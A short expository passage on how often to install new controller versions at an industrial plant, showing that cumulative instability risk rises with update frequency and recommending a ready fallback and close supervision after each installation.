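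The more often a new version of the controller is installed, the greater the chance that at least one version will be unstable on the plant. If each version had a 1 percent chance of being unstable, one installation a year would carry a 1 percent risk that year. Installing a new version every other day for three months, about 45 in all, would raise the risk to 36 percent. For a plant that changes slowly, it is therefore safer to collect more data and update less often.

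The previous version should stay ready as a fallback. Staff at the Yokkaichi plant say they would return to the current model if a new one failed. Any fallback has to take over in time, so supervision should be closest in the first hours after each installation.
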